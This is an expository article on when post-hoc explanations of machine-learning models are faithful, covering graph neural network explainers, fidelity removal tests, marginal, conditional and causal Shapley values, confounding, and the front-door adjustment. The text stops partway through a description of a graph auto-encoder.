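# Causal accounts of when post-hoc explanations are faithful to a model

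## What does a post-hoc explanation claim, and when is it faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method, the explainer, produces after the model has been trained. It usually lists the parts of the input that the model relied on, such as words in a sentence, pixels in an image, or bonds in a molecule. People want such lists because they can't read a neural network's reasons for an answer off its weights. But an explainer can return a plausible list that has little to do with how the model got its answer. Causal accounts address this problem by treating the list as a claim that these parts of the input caused the output. The aim is to work out when that claim is true and why explainers sometimes get it wrong.

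Our example is a small molecule, drawn as a graph G with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Six carbon atoms form a ring, and one of them is also bonded to a nitrogen, which is bonded to two oxygens. The nitrogen and its two oxygens form a nitro group, NO₂. Leaving out the hydrogens, G has nine atoms and nine bonds. A trained model f takes G and returns a probability of 0.90 that the molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes mutations in bacteria. The molecule and its probabilities are fictional, but much of the literature uses this task. The MUTAG dataset has 4,337 molecules labeled for their mutagenic effect on a species of Salmonella.

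A feature attribution gives every input feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. One of the simplest methods, Input×Gradient, multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. If the model f were linear, with f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, feature i would get the score wᵢxᵢ, and the scores would add up to the output. Neural networks are not linear, so their scores are harder to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that treating a map of scores as an explanation means assuming that the parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fits a carbon ring poorly, since six bonds make a ring only when all six are present.

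An explanatory subgraph is a yes-or-no version of the same thing. It is a set of nodes and edges that, according to the explainer, produced the prediction. For the toy molecule, it might be the nitro group with its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. In practice, many explainers score the edges and keep the top few, so the two forms differ little.

### How a graph neural network reaches a prediction

The model in the example is a graph neural network (GNN), which classifies graphs or nodes by passing messages along edges. Each atom starts with a vector, a list of numbers that records, say, which element it is, and the network updates all the vectors in rounds. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into three steps. The network computes a message between neighbouring nodes from their current vectors, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and computes the node's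 new vector from the combined message and the old vector. After one round, the nitrogen's vector reflects the two oxygens and the carbon next to it. After two rounds, that carbon's vector reflects the oxygens too. As *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes, k rounds bring in information from nodes up to k steps away, every node uses the same update rule, and the order of a node's neighbours doesn't affect the result. To classify a whole molecule, the network pools the final vectors into one and turns that into class probabilities.

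A GNN passes messages between atoms along bonds, so deleting a bond changes the messages that the atoms at both ends receive and, through those atoms, the vectors of atoms farther away.

### The search for an explanatory subgraph

Most explainers for GNNs look for a small piece of the graph that keeps the prediction. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, put the family into one formula. Write G′ for a masked version of G, in which the explainer has switched off some edges or features, and Ŷ for the predicted label. The explainer should

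maximise I(Ŷ; G′) subject to |G′| ≤ K,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and K is a size limit. Without the limit the search would be pointless, because G itself preserves its own prediction perfectly.

Ying and colleagues expand the objective as H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | G = G′). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is sure of one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. The model is fixed during the search, so the first term is a constant, and what remains is to minimise the second: find the fragment on which f is least uncertain. (Strictly, mutual information averages over many possible values of G′, and here there is only one fragment at a time, so the name is a little generous.)

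Taken literally, this objective has a hole in it. Low uncertainty can mean confidence in the wrong class. Suppose f gives the nitro group alone a probability of 0.85 of being mutagenic, and gives two neighbouring ring bonds alone a probability of 0.02. The entropies are about 0.42 and 0.10, so the formula prefers the ring bonds, on which f gives the opposite answer. The form that Ying and colleagues optimise in practice is a cross-entropy,

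minimise −log P(Ŷ = ŷ | G′),

where ŷ is the label that f gave to the whole graph. Now the nitro group scores 0.16 and the ring bonds score 3.91, and the nitro group wins as it should. Ying and colleagues offer this form as a computationally efficient one for users who want to know why a model predicts a certain label. It also repairs the objective, and it is the version to have in mind when people speak of the mutual-information search.

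Trying every fragment is infeasible for larger molecules. The toy molecule has 2⁹ = 512 sets of bonds, but a molecule with thirty bonds has over a billion. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, therefore learns a soft mask. It assigns each edge a real number, maps that number to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the edge by the result, so a bond can be 70 per cent present. It then runs f on the masked graph, measures the cross-entropy, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent. Extra penalties keep the mask small and push its values towards 0 or 1. Finally, it drops the edges with low values and returns the rest as the explanation. It learns a new mask for every prediction.

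Ying and colleagues justify the soft mask with Jensen's inequality, but they apply it in the wrong direction. The original objective is the uncertainty averaged over random subgraphs. They replace it with the uncertainty on a single average graph and, assuming convexity, call the result an upper bound. For a convex function, the value at the average is at most the average of the values, so the replacement is a lower bound, and reducing it need not reduce the original objective. They concede that the convexity assumption fails for neural networks anyway and rely on the method's experimental results. That is reasonable as engineering, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the thresholded subgraph, which is what the user sees, keeps the prediction that the soft-masked graph kept.

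PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced, has the same objective but trains one small network to explain many graphs. For each edge this network takes the vectors that the trained GNN has computed for the two end nodes and returns a score ω. The method then samples a graph in which the edge has weight

σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ),

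where σ is the squashing function, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a "temperature". As τ falls towards zero the weights approach plain 0s and 1s, with an edge present with probability σ(ω). PGExplainer runs f on the sampled graphs, compares the output with f's output on the full graph by cross-entropy, and updates the small network. Because it averages over samples, it does not need the step through Jensen's inequality. And because all graphs share the small network, a new molecule needs no new training, which made PGExplainer up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

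### Faithful, plausible, consistent

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

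They illustrate the gap with an imaginary text explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because they could spot the model's mistakes from the highlighted punctuation, yet every explanation would be false. So a gain in users' performance is not evidence of faithfulness either.

Work on MUTAG shows how easily researchers can judge an explanation by its plausibility instead of its faithfulness. Ying and colleagues judged GNNExplainer correct for picking out carbon rings along with NO₂ and NH₂ groups, because these are known to be mutagenic. A year later, Luo and colleagues showed a molecule for which GNNExplainer returned carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer returned both NO₂ groups. They counted the rings as an error because rings are common in harmless molecules too.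 Both judgments rest on chemistry and the dataset, and neither establishes whether the trained network used the rings. It may well have, for instance by detecting a nitro group attached to a ring.

*GraphFramEx* (2022) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the phenomenon in the world. The two explanations can differ completely. For example, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that a classifier that ignores its input is trivially explainable, even when the task is not.

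A post-hoc explanation can be faithful in this sense without having influenced the prediction, because it is produced afterwards. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates whether an explanation reflects the decision process from whether the prediction depends on reasoning the model wrote beforehand. For post-hoc explanations, the relevant causes of the prediction are the parts of the input.

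Consistency is a more modest property. An explainer is consistent if it gives the same explanation for the same input on repeated runs, which GNNExplainer does not always do. Inconsistency is a reason to doubt an explainer's output, but consistency is not enough reason to trust it, since a program that always returned the first two bonds in the file would be consistent and explain nothing.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will always go wrong on some input. They would rather know for which models, tasks or regions of the input an explainer is faithful enough to use.

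### Two removal tests

If people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, the obvious alternative is to experiment on the model. Keep only G′ and see whether the prediction survives: that is the test of sufficiency. Delete G′ and see whether the prediction goes away: that is the test of necessity, which work on text models calls comprehensiveness. Write p(·) for the probability that f gives to the class in question, and G∖G′ for the graph without the explanation. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, who average over many graphs, the two fidelity scores are

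Fid₊ = average of p(G) − p(G∖G′)

Fid₋ = average of p(G) − p(G′).

A good explanation has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋, and some researchers report the difference, Fid_Δ = Fid₊ − Fid₋. For the toy molecule, suppose the explanation is the nitro group and f outputs 0.05 once the group's two bonds are removed. Then Fid₊ is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, Fid₋ is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and Fid_Δ is 0.80.

The two tests can give different results. If f's prediction required both the ring and the nitro group, deleting the group would change the prediction, but the group alone would not be enough to produce it. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes that the mutual-information objective used in the usual search captures sufficiency. That objective does not penalise an explainer for returning a fragment the prediction does not require.

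The details of the formulas affect what the scores measure. *GInX-Eval* (2023) takes the absolute value of each difference, so that a rise in one graph cannot cancel a fall in another, and measures p for the graph's true label. When f has misclassified a molecule, the score therefore measures changes in the probability of a class that f did not choose. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human-provided labels in faithfulness tests for a similar reason, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Another version counts only whether the predicted class is correct before and after removal. Siegel and colleagues, writing about free-text explanations, show that this kind of all-or-nothing counting can miss large changes. With a threshold at one half, a move from 49 to 51 per cent counts as an effect, but a move from 1 to 49 per cent does not.

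Well-known explainers can score poorly on removal tests. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers using a score they call pertinence. They deleted edges one at a time, starting with the edge the explainer ranked highest, and recorded how often the model's output fell below its level under a random order of deletion. The baseline for a random ranking is 0.5. On node classification, GNNExplainer's edge scores reached 0.54, against 0.86 for Input×Gradient, although GNNExplainer's node-feature scores did far better, at 0.90. The edge result needs qualifying because pertinence counts ties as failures, which lowers scores, and because it tests deletion, whereas GNNExplainer searches for what is enough to keep the prediction. Still, these results give little support for assuming that GNNExplainer's top edges are the ones the model could not do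 without.

All such tests assume that we can learn something about f's behaviour on the whole from its behaviour on a fragment. Zheng and colleagues doubt this assumption for this kind of case, because an NO₂ group with two bonds is far smaller than the molecules f was trained on.

### The vocabulary of causes

The causal accounts put these worries in terms that come from the general study of cause and effect, and house fires are enough to introduce them. Larger fires do more damage. Dispatchers send more engines to larger fires. Each engine brings one hose, and hoses limit the damage. A structural causal model is a set of variables with arrows and equations for which ones determine which:

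engines = size

hoses = engines

damage = 30 × size − 5 × hoses

Suppose half of all fires have size 1 and half have size 5. The records will show $25,000 in damage where one engine came and $125,000 where five came. A naive reader would conclude that fire engines cause damage.

An intervention, such as do(engines = 5), sets a variable from outside. It cuts the arrow from size to engines and leaves the other equations unchanged. Average damage is 65 when five engines are sent to every fire and 85 when one is sent. So four more engines reduce damage by 20 on average, although they appear from the records to increase it by 100.

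The size of the fire is a confounder, a common cause of engines and damage that makes them go together beyond any effect of one on the other. The route engines ← size → damage is a back-door path, so called because it leaves the supposed cause through an arrow that points into it. An analyst who cannot intervene may still be able to block this path by comparing fires of the same size and then averaging over sizes:

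E[damage | do(engines = x)] = Σₛ E[damage | engines = x, size = s] · P(size = s).

This only works if dispatchers sometimes depart from their rule. If no small fire ever got five engines, the records have nothing to compare.

Hoses are a mediator, meaning they lie on the causal path from engines to damage. Comparing only fires with the same number of hoses would be a mistake, because it would hold fixed what engines affect damage through.

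In a GNN, the input graph is the cause, the predicted label is the effect, and the vectors in the middle layers are mediators. Anyone with a copy of the model f can set its input at will, so each removal test is an intervention, do(G = G′) for sufficiency and do(G = G∖G′) for necessity. Since f computes its output from its input alone, a back-door path between them seems to be ruled out, but Zhao and colleagues include one in their causal diagram, through a variable that stands for the overall distribution of graphs.

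## Can the link between a model's input and its output be confounded?

The link between a fixed model's input and its output can't be confounded when the experimenter sets the inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the standard argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Critics mostly accept their reasoning about the model but doubt that users want an explanation of the model alone.

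### Numbers in a program and the things they record

The argument starts with the distinction between a real feature and the number fed to the program. Normally the two match. For example, the file lists nine atoms because the molecule has nine. But anyone can edit the file, and deleting a bond there doesn't change the molecule itself.

The next premise is that the input numbers alone determine the output, meaning the 0.90 that f returns, not the molecule's real effect on bacteria. The molecule's real features affect this output only through those numbers. If we set all the numbers ourselves, we cut the arrows from the real features to the inputs, leaving nothing that could affect both the inputs and the output.

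Setting only some of the inputs takes one more step. Suppose f has inputs X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the real features behind them share a cause. In ordinary data there is then a back-door path, X₁ ← common cause → X₂ → output, and it does confound the records. But the path runs through X₂, which is itself an input and therefore visible. The adjustment formula from the fire example applies, with the other inputs in the place of the size of the fire:

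E[output | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(x₂, x₃),

where the sum runs over all values of x₂ and x₃. The weights are P(x₂, x₃), how common each pair is in the data as a whole, and they ignore the value of x₁. Statisticians call this the marginal distribution of X₂ and X₃. The conditional distribution P(x₂, x₃ | x₁) would bring the confounding back, because learning x₁ also tells us something about the other features.

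The derivation is sound, and it doesn't require knowing how the real features affect one another. Combinations missing from the records could stop the fire analyst, but they aren't a problem here because a program returns an output for any combination of inputs, including those that never occur.

### Shapley values and two ways to average

The argument matters most for Shapley values, a popular kind of feature attribution that comes from game theory. Each feature is a player, and v(S) is the average output when we know only the features in the set S. Add the features one at a time, note how much v changes when feature i joins, and average this change over all possible orders:

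φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, and a feature that never changes v gets a score of zero.

The model f can't run with missing inputs, so we have to choose values for the features outside S. Conditional Shapley values average over the values those features take when the features in S have their known values, while marginal Shapley values average over the values they take in the data as a whole. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP software in 2017, defined their scores with the conditional average and computed the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal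 average is the right quantity, and that later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately made it worse.

A model with two features shows the difference. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so that f ignores x₂ completely. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree 90 per cent of the time. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide. With conditional averaging,

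v(∅) = 0.5, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.9, v({1, 2}) = 1

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3

φ₂ = ½[(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2.

With marginal averaging, fixing x₂ leaves x₁ at its overall average, so v({2}) is 0.5. Then φ₁ = ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0.

So conditional averaging gives two fifths of the credit to a feature that f never uses. In the original version of the example, by Janzing and colleagues, the features always agree and each gets 0.25. They point out that this doesn't break the rule that idle players get nothing, because the rule applies to v, and under conditional averaging x₂ does change v, from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is correct for this v, but v is the wrong game to use.

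Their experiments add less, because the result was close to guaranteed. They used linear models and took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the true contribution of feature j, where αⱼ is its weight. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this value than conditional ones did, but for a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly that value.

The same expression shows that marginal averaging gives a score of zero to a feature whose value equals its average, however heavily the model weights that feature. Unused features always score zero too, so a score of zero isn't enough to conclude that the model ignores a feature.

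The choice between conditional and interventional averaging can affect payments. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) studies markets that pay data sellers according to Shapley values. If two sellers offer identical features, each should get half. Under conditional averaging, a seller who lists the same feature again under a false name gets two thirds. The paper designs a market that uses interventional averaging and proves that its rewards resist this trick. Interventional averaging alone doesn't prevent it, though. If a model put equal weight on three identical columns, symmetry would give each column a third under either method, so the seller with two of them would still get two thirds.

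### Impossible inputs

Marginal averaging can give substantial weight to inputs that rarely or never occur. To compute v({1}) in the example, it gives the input (1, 0) a weight of one half, although only 10 per cent of real cases with x₁ = 1 have x₂ = 0. If the features always agreed, (1, 0) would never occur. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues cite this as the main complaint against the marginal approach. Networks aren't trained to produce sensible outputs for such inputs, so the scores may depend on arbitrary ones.

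Suppose the two features always agree, and compare f = x₁ with a second model, g = x₁ · x₂. The two models give the same output on every input that can occur. At (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, while the marginal values are 0.5 and 0 for f, and 0.25 and 0.25 for g. An explanation meant to report what the model relied on should distinguish f from g, because g uses x₂ and f doesn't. Someone who cares only about how a model behaves on real data could reasonably ignore this difference.

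With a neural network, nobody can check the formula to see which case applies, so the evidence has to come from running the model on inputs like (1, 0). The argument about real features and program inputs doesn't settle whether the strangeness of those inputs is a confounder, as the causal diagram of Zhao and colleagues implies.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Chen and colleagues think the choice between the two kinds of averaging depends on what the user wants to know. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

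They argue for marginal Shapley values using the example of a bank that turns down a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. This test, too, favours one side by design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The test also doesn't match the advice an applicant needs, since taking a better job changes several features at once, whereas the test changes one feature at a time and leaves the rest alone.

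For conditional Shapley values, they used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. Spreading credit over a correlated group is useful to a biologist choosing genes to test, because the gene that Lasso kept may not be the one that affects the drug response. But this result is about the genes, and giving credit to a gene with zero weight describes the Lasso model incorrectly.

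In another example, Chen and colleagues used data from a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help find models that track a protected attribute through proxies, though they admit a simple correlation analysis would too.

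Conditional averaging is still a matter of association. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, want real causes in the explanation, so they reject the separation between real features and program inputs. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where the intervention happens in the world, and the features outside S respond to it as they would there. The result depends on what causes what. Take f = x₁ again, with 90 per cent agreement. If X₁ drives X₂, or if some third thing drives both, then forcing X₂ to 1 leaves X₁ alone and v({2}) is 0.5. If X₂ drives X₁, forcing X₂ to 1 makes X₁ equal to 1 in 90 per cent of cases and v({2}) is 0.9.

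| What happens to the dropped features | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Causal, if X₁ drives X₂ or a third cause drives both | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if X₂ drives X₁ | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Heskes and colleagues' main example is bike rental in Washington, D.C. They trained a model on the date and the weather, and compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and season affects temperature. Causal Shapley values gave season part of the credit, so they explained the two days differently. Each causal Shapley value can also be split into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other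 features, whereas marginal values contain only the direct part.

This is reasonable to want to know about bike rental, but computing it requires the user to supply at least a partial causal ordering of the features, and any mistake in that ordering affects the scores. Causal Shapley values also explain the model together with the system that supplies its inputs. If a model used only temperature, changing the season entered would not change its output, yet season would still get credit because it influences temperature in the world. The marginal average is the right one for faithfulness to the model alone.

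In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) approach the dispute by distinguishing several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. In the example, x₂ is irrelevant in some of these senses but not others. It is functionally irrelevant, because f never changes with it. It is statistically relevant taken alone, because it is associated with the output, but it adds nothing once we know x₁, and dropping it would not make the best possible predictor any worse. Whether it is causally relevant depends on whether X₂ drives X₁.

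Some of these senses coincide under certain conditions, as association and causation do when an experimenter assigns the feature at random. Raskutti and colleagues also warn that a causal Shapley value can be zero for a feature that matters, because it averages changes that may be positive for some sets of features and negative for others.

### Where confounding can still enter

The argument by Janzing and colleagues covers statements about how a model's inputs affect its output. Explanations often go beyond this, for example by mentioning variables that aren't inputs. Suppose someone says that f classified a molecule as mutagenic because it is heavy. The inputs to f are only atoms and bonds, not weight. Adding a nitro group makes a molecule heavier and also raises f's output, so weight and output will be correlated even if nothing in f tracks weight. The nitro group is an ordinary confounder.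 Explanations that use concepts, such as "outdoors" for a photograph, can be confounded in the same way, and the problem is worse when the concept has unrecorded causes.

Confounding also returns when people mistake an effect on the model's prediction for an effect in the world. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will raise its prediction when we enter higher sales, even though the sales don't cause drownings. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* to examine when such an inference is safe. For features that are 0 or 1, they switch one feature from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the predicted probability over a dataset. Their first theorem states that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. The theorem assumes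 that the model has learned the true conditional probabilities, that no variables are missing, that no input is an effect of the outcome, and that the only independences in the data are those the causal graph implies.

Under these assumptions, the theorem is right that a non-zero average marks a direct cause, but a zero average doesn't rule one out, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose X₁ influences X₂ so that they agree 90 per cent of the time, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. Suppose also that the probability of the outcome is 0.2 when both are 0, 0.6 when only X₁ is 1, 0.8 when only X₂ is 1, and 0.4 when both are 1. Changing X₁ from 0 to 1 raises this probability by 0.4 when X₂ is 0 and lowers it by 0.4 when X₂ is 1. The example meets all the assumptions, and the average is zero even though X₁ is a direct cause.

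An accurate model may also fail to meet the assumption that it has learned the true probabilities. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on a simulated insurance system in which damage to the car, its value and theft directly determine the cost. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6 per cent accurate. By average intervention effect, the regression's top six features all described damage or theft, while the forest's top five included two levels of accident severity, which is not a direct cause. If both models had learned the true probabilities, their effects would have been the same. The forest does depend on accident severity, but a user would be wrong to infer that severity directly determines repair costs.

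A related error has a different source. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed makes its causes go together even if they are unrelated. In an example by Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients with diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. But at a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96 per cent after a small breakfast (C = 20) and about 3 per cent after a larger one (C = 60), because the larger breakfast already accounts for the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

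Martin and Haufe's remedy is to intervene on the other features and merely observe the one under study. The contribution of feature Xⱼ alongside a set S becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and they average it with the usual Shapley weights. Setting glucose from outside cuts the arrow from breakfast to glucose, so breakfast no longer carries any information about diabetes and scores zero. Glucose keeps its credit, even though it is an effect of diabetes, because the method still counts ordinary association for the feature under study. The method needs a causal graph, and its scores no longer add up to the prediction.

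Giving breakfast a score of zero is an improvement for someone studying diabetes, but it would be a mistake for someone studying a trained classifier. A good classifier has to adjust for breakfast, so entering a larger breakfast lowers its output, and the negative score is correct. Martin and Haufe state openly that they use the best possible predictor for each set of features and set aside the quirks of any particular model.

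In comparisons across many trained models, the training settings are another kind of confounder because they are a common cause of prediction and explanation. Settings such as the choice of optimiser or the amount of regularisation affect both what a model predicts and what an explainer returns for it. They can't confound anything within a single model, where they are constant.

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, used this structure to measure how closely explanations and predictions are related. They took a public collection of 30,000 small image classifiers that had the same architecture and random seed but were trained with randomly drawn settings. For a given image, they estimated how much changing a setting altered the prediction and how much it altered the explanation, then correlated the two effects. They tested four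 explainers that score pixels: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. As a benchmark, they added a dummy explainer that returns the prediction itself, for which the correlation is perfect.

None of the four explainers came close to the benchmark. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation rose with model accuracy but stayed moderate. Karimi and colleagues then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the explanations, which weakens the influence that the settings have on the explanations through the predictions. The resulting drop in correlation roughly estimates the size of that influence. The four explainers fell further behind the benchmark as the models got more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the settings' influence did not pass through the predictions.

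Karimi and colleagues conclude that something other than the prediction shapes these explanations, and that the problem is worst in the models people are most likely to deploy. The networks had only 4,970 parameters each, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones. More basically, dependence on the prediction is a poor measure of faithfulness. Training settings determine a model's weights, and the weights determine how it reaches its answer. Two models can both label a photograph "ship", one because of the hull and the other because of the water. A faithful explainer would highlight different pixels for the two, so it would respond to training settings even when the prediction stayed the same. Under this measure, that response counts against the explainer just as an error would.

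## Does removing part of an input introduce a confounder?

A removal test often runs a model on an input unlike anything in its training data, such as a nitro group without the rest of its molecule. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that this mismatch confounds the link between the subgraph and the prediction, and offers a method for removing its influence. Removal tests can go badly wrong, as the paper argues, and testing on realistic inputs is a sensible response. The paper's causal derivation is less convincing because, for a single trained model, it reduces to averaging the model's output over realistic inputs, which others were already doing.

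### A correct explanation that fails the test

Their example comes from TR3, an artificial dataset of 3,000 graphs. Each graph is a random tree with a house, a cycle or a crane attached, and the classifier predicts which shape it is. Wu and colleagues took a graph that a trained GNN had correctly classified as "house" and ran the GNN on two fragments of it. The probability of "house" was only 0.21 for the house by itself, but 0.70 for another fragment that held less of the information that distinguishes a house. A sufficiency test would therefore rank the worse explanation higher.

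The same thing happened across whole datasets. On TR3, full graphs scored 0.958 and the attached shapes alone scored 0.438. On MNIST superpixels, a dataset of 70,000 images of handwritten digits converted into graphs of 75 nodes, full graphs scored 0.982 and the digits alone scored 0.408. Both full-graph scores equal the classifiers' accuracies, so the scores are probably shares of graphs classified correctly rather than average probabilities. If so, the TR3 classifier was right about 44 per cent of the bare shapes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three classes.

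The house is the correct explanation of the label, because the dataset is built so that the house determines the label. But the network may not have relied on the house alone. It may have learned to detect a house joined to a tree, in which case 0.21 correctly indicates that the house by itself isn't enough. Wu and colleagues concede that their ground-truth explanations might not exactly match the model's decision process. But they found that the network labelled many kinds of fragments "cycle", which looks more like a default output for unfamiliar graphs than a learned rule about trees.

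### Distribution shift as a common cause

Wu and colleagues draw a causal diagram with four variables: the full graph G, the explanatory subgraph G′, the prediction Y and the distribution shift D. Arrows run from G and D to G′, and from G′ and D to Y. This leaves a back-door path, G′ ← D → Y.

A distribution shift is a difference between two sets of inputs, so it is hard to see how it could cause anything. An appendix defines D more concretely as the combination of the training data, the model's weights and the explainer. The training data determine the weights, and the weights affect the explainer because many explainers compute their scores from the model's gradients. Some explainers also learn directly from the training data. D therefore affects the subgraph G′ through the explainer, which selects it, and the prediction Y through the weights, which the model uses to compute Y from G′.

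If we had records of D, we could adjust for it as in the fire example. Wu and colleagues consider D unobservable, so they use a different method.

### The front-door adjustment

That method comes from *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995), which shows that an effect can sometimes be measured despite an unobserved common cause. In the paper's example, an unmeasured gene makes people crave nicotine and also gives them lung cancer, so smoking and cancer would go together even if smoking were harmless. But if smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke, then records of smoking, tar and cancer are enough to work out the effect of smoking on cancer.

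Start with the effect of smoking on tar. The only other route between them is smoking ← gene → cancer ← tar, and it is closed because cancer is a collider that nobody has held fixed. So the records can be taken at face value:

P(tar | do(smoking)) = P(tar | smoking).

Next comes the effect of tar on cancer. Here there is an open back-door path, tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer. Smoking lies on this path and is in the records, so we can block the path by comparing people with the same smoking habits and averaging:

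P(cancer | do(tar)) = Σₓ′ P(cancer | tar, x′) · P(x′),

where x′ runs over the smoking habits in the population. Finally, since smoking acts only through tar, we can chain the two effects together. Writing x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′).

In a fictional example, half of the population smokes, and tar is present in 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers. The cancer rate is 30 per cent for smokers with tar, 20 per cent for smokers without it, 15 per cent for non-smokers with tar and 5 per cent for non-smokers without it. As a result, 28 per cent of smokers and 7 per cent of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 21 points. The formula gives a cancer rate of 20.5 per cent if everyone were made to smoke and 14.5 per cent if everyone were made not to. Smoking therefore accounts for only 6 points of the gap, and the gene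 accounts for the other 15.

The formula requires that the mediator carry the whole effect, that no back-door path be open between the cause and the mediator, and that holding the cause fixed block every back-door path between the mediator and the outcome. *An Illustrated Proof of Front-Door Adjustment Theorem* (Javidian and Valtorta, 2018) adds that every combination of cause and mediator must have some chance of occurring. Real mediators rarely meet these conditions. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) describes this as a common criticism of the method, because whatever confounds the cause and the outcome often affects the mediator as well.

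Wu and colleagues put the subgraph in the place of smoking and the prediction in the place of cancer. In the place of tar they put a completed graph G*, which contains the subgraph and fills in the rest realistically. For a particular subgraph s,

P(Y | do(G′ = s)) = Σ_g P(g | s) · Σₛ′ P(Y | g, s′) · P(s′),

where g runs over completed graphs and s′ over subgraphs. They draw no arrow from D to G*, because completed graphs are supposed to follow the data distribution. For necessity tests, they make the same kind of estimate for the graph without the explanation and subtract it from the estimate for the full graph.

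### Completing a subgraph

A conditional variational graph auto-encoder (CVGAE) generates the completed graphs. Its encoder gives each node a mean and a variance, and the program draws a random vector for the node from that distribution. Its decoder takes the vectors of two nodes and returns the probability of an edge between them. Doing this for every pair of nodes produces a graph, and new random draws produce a different one.

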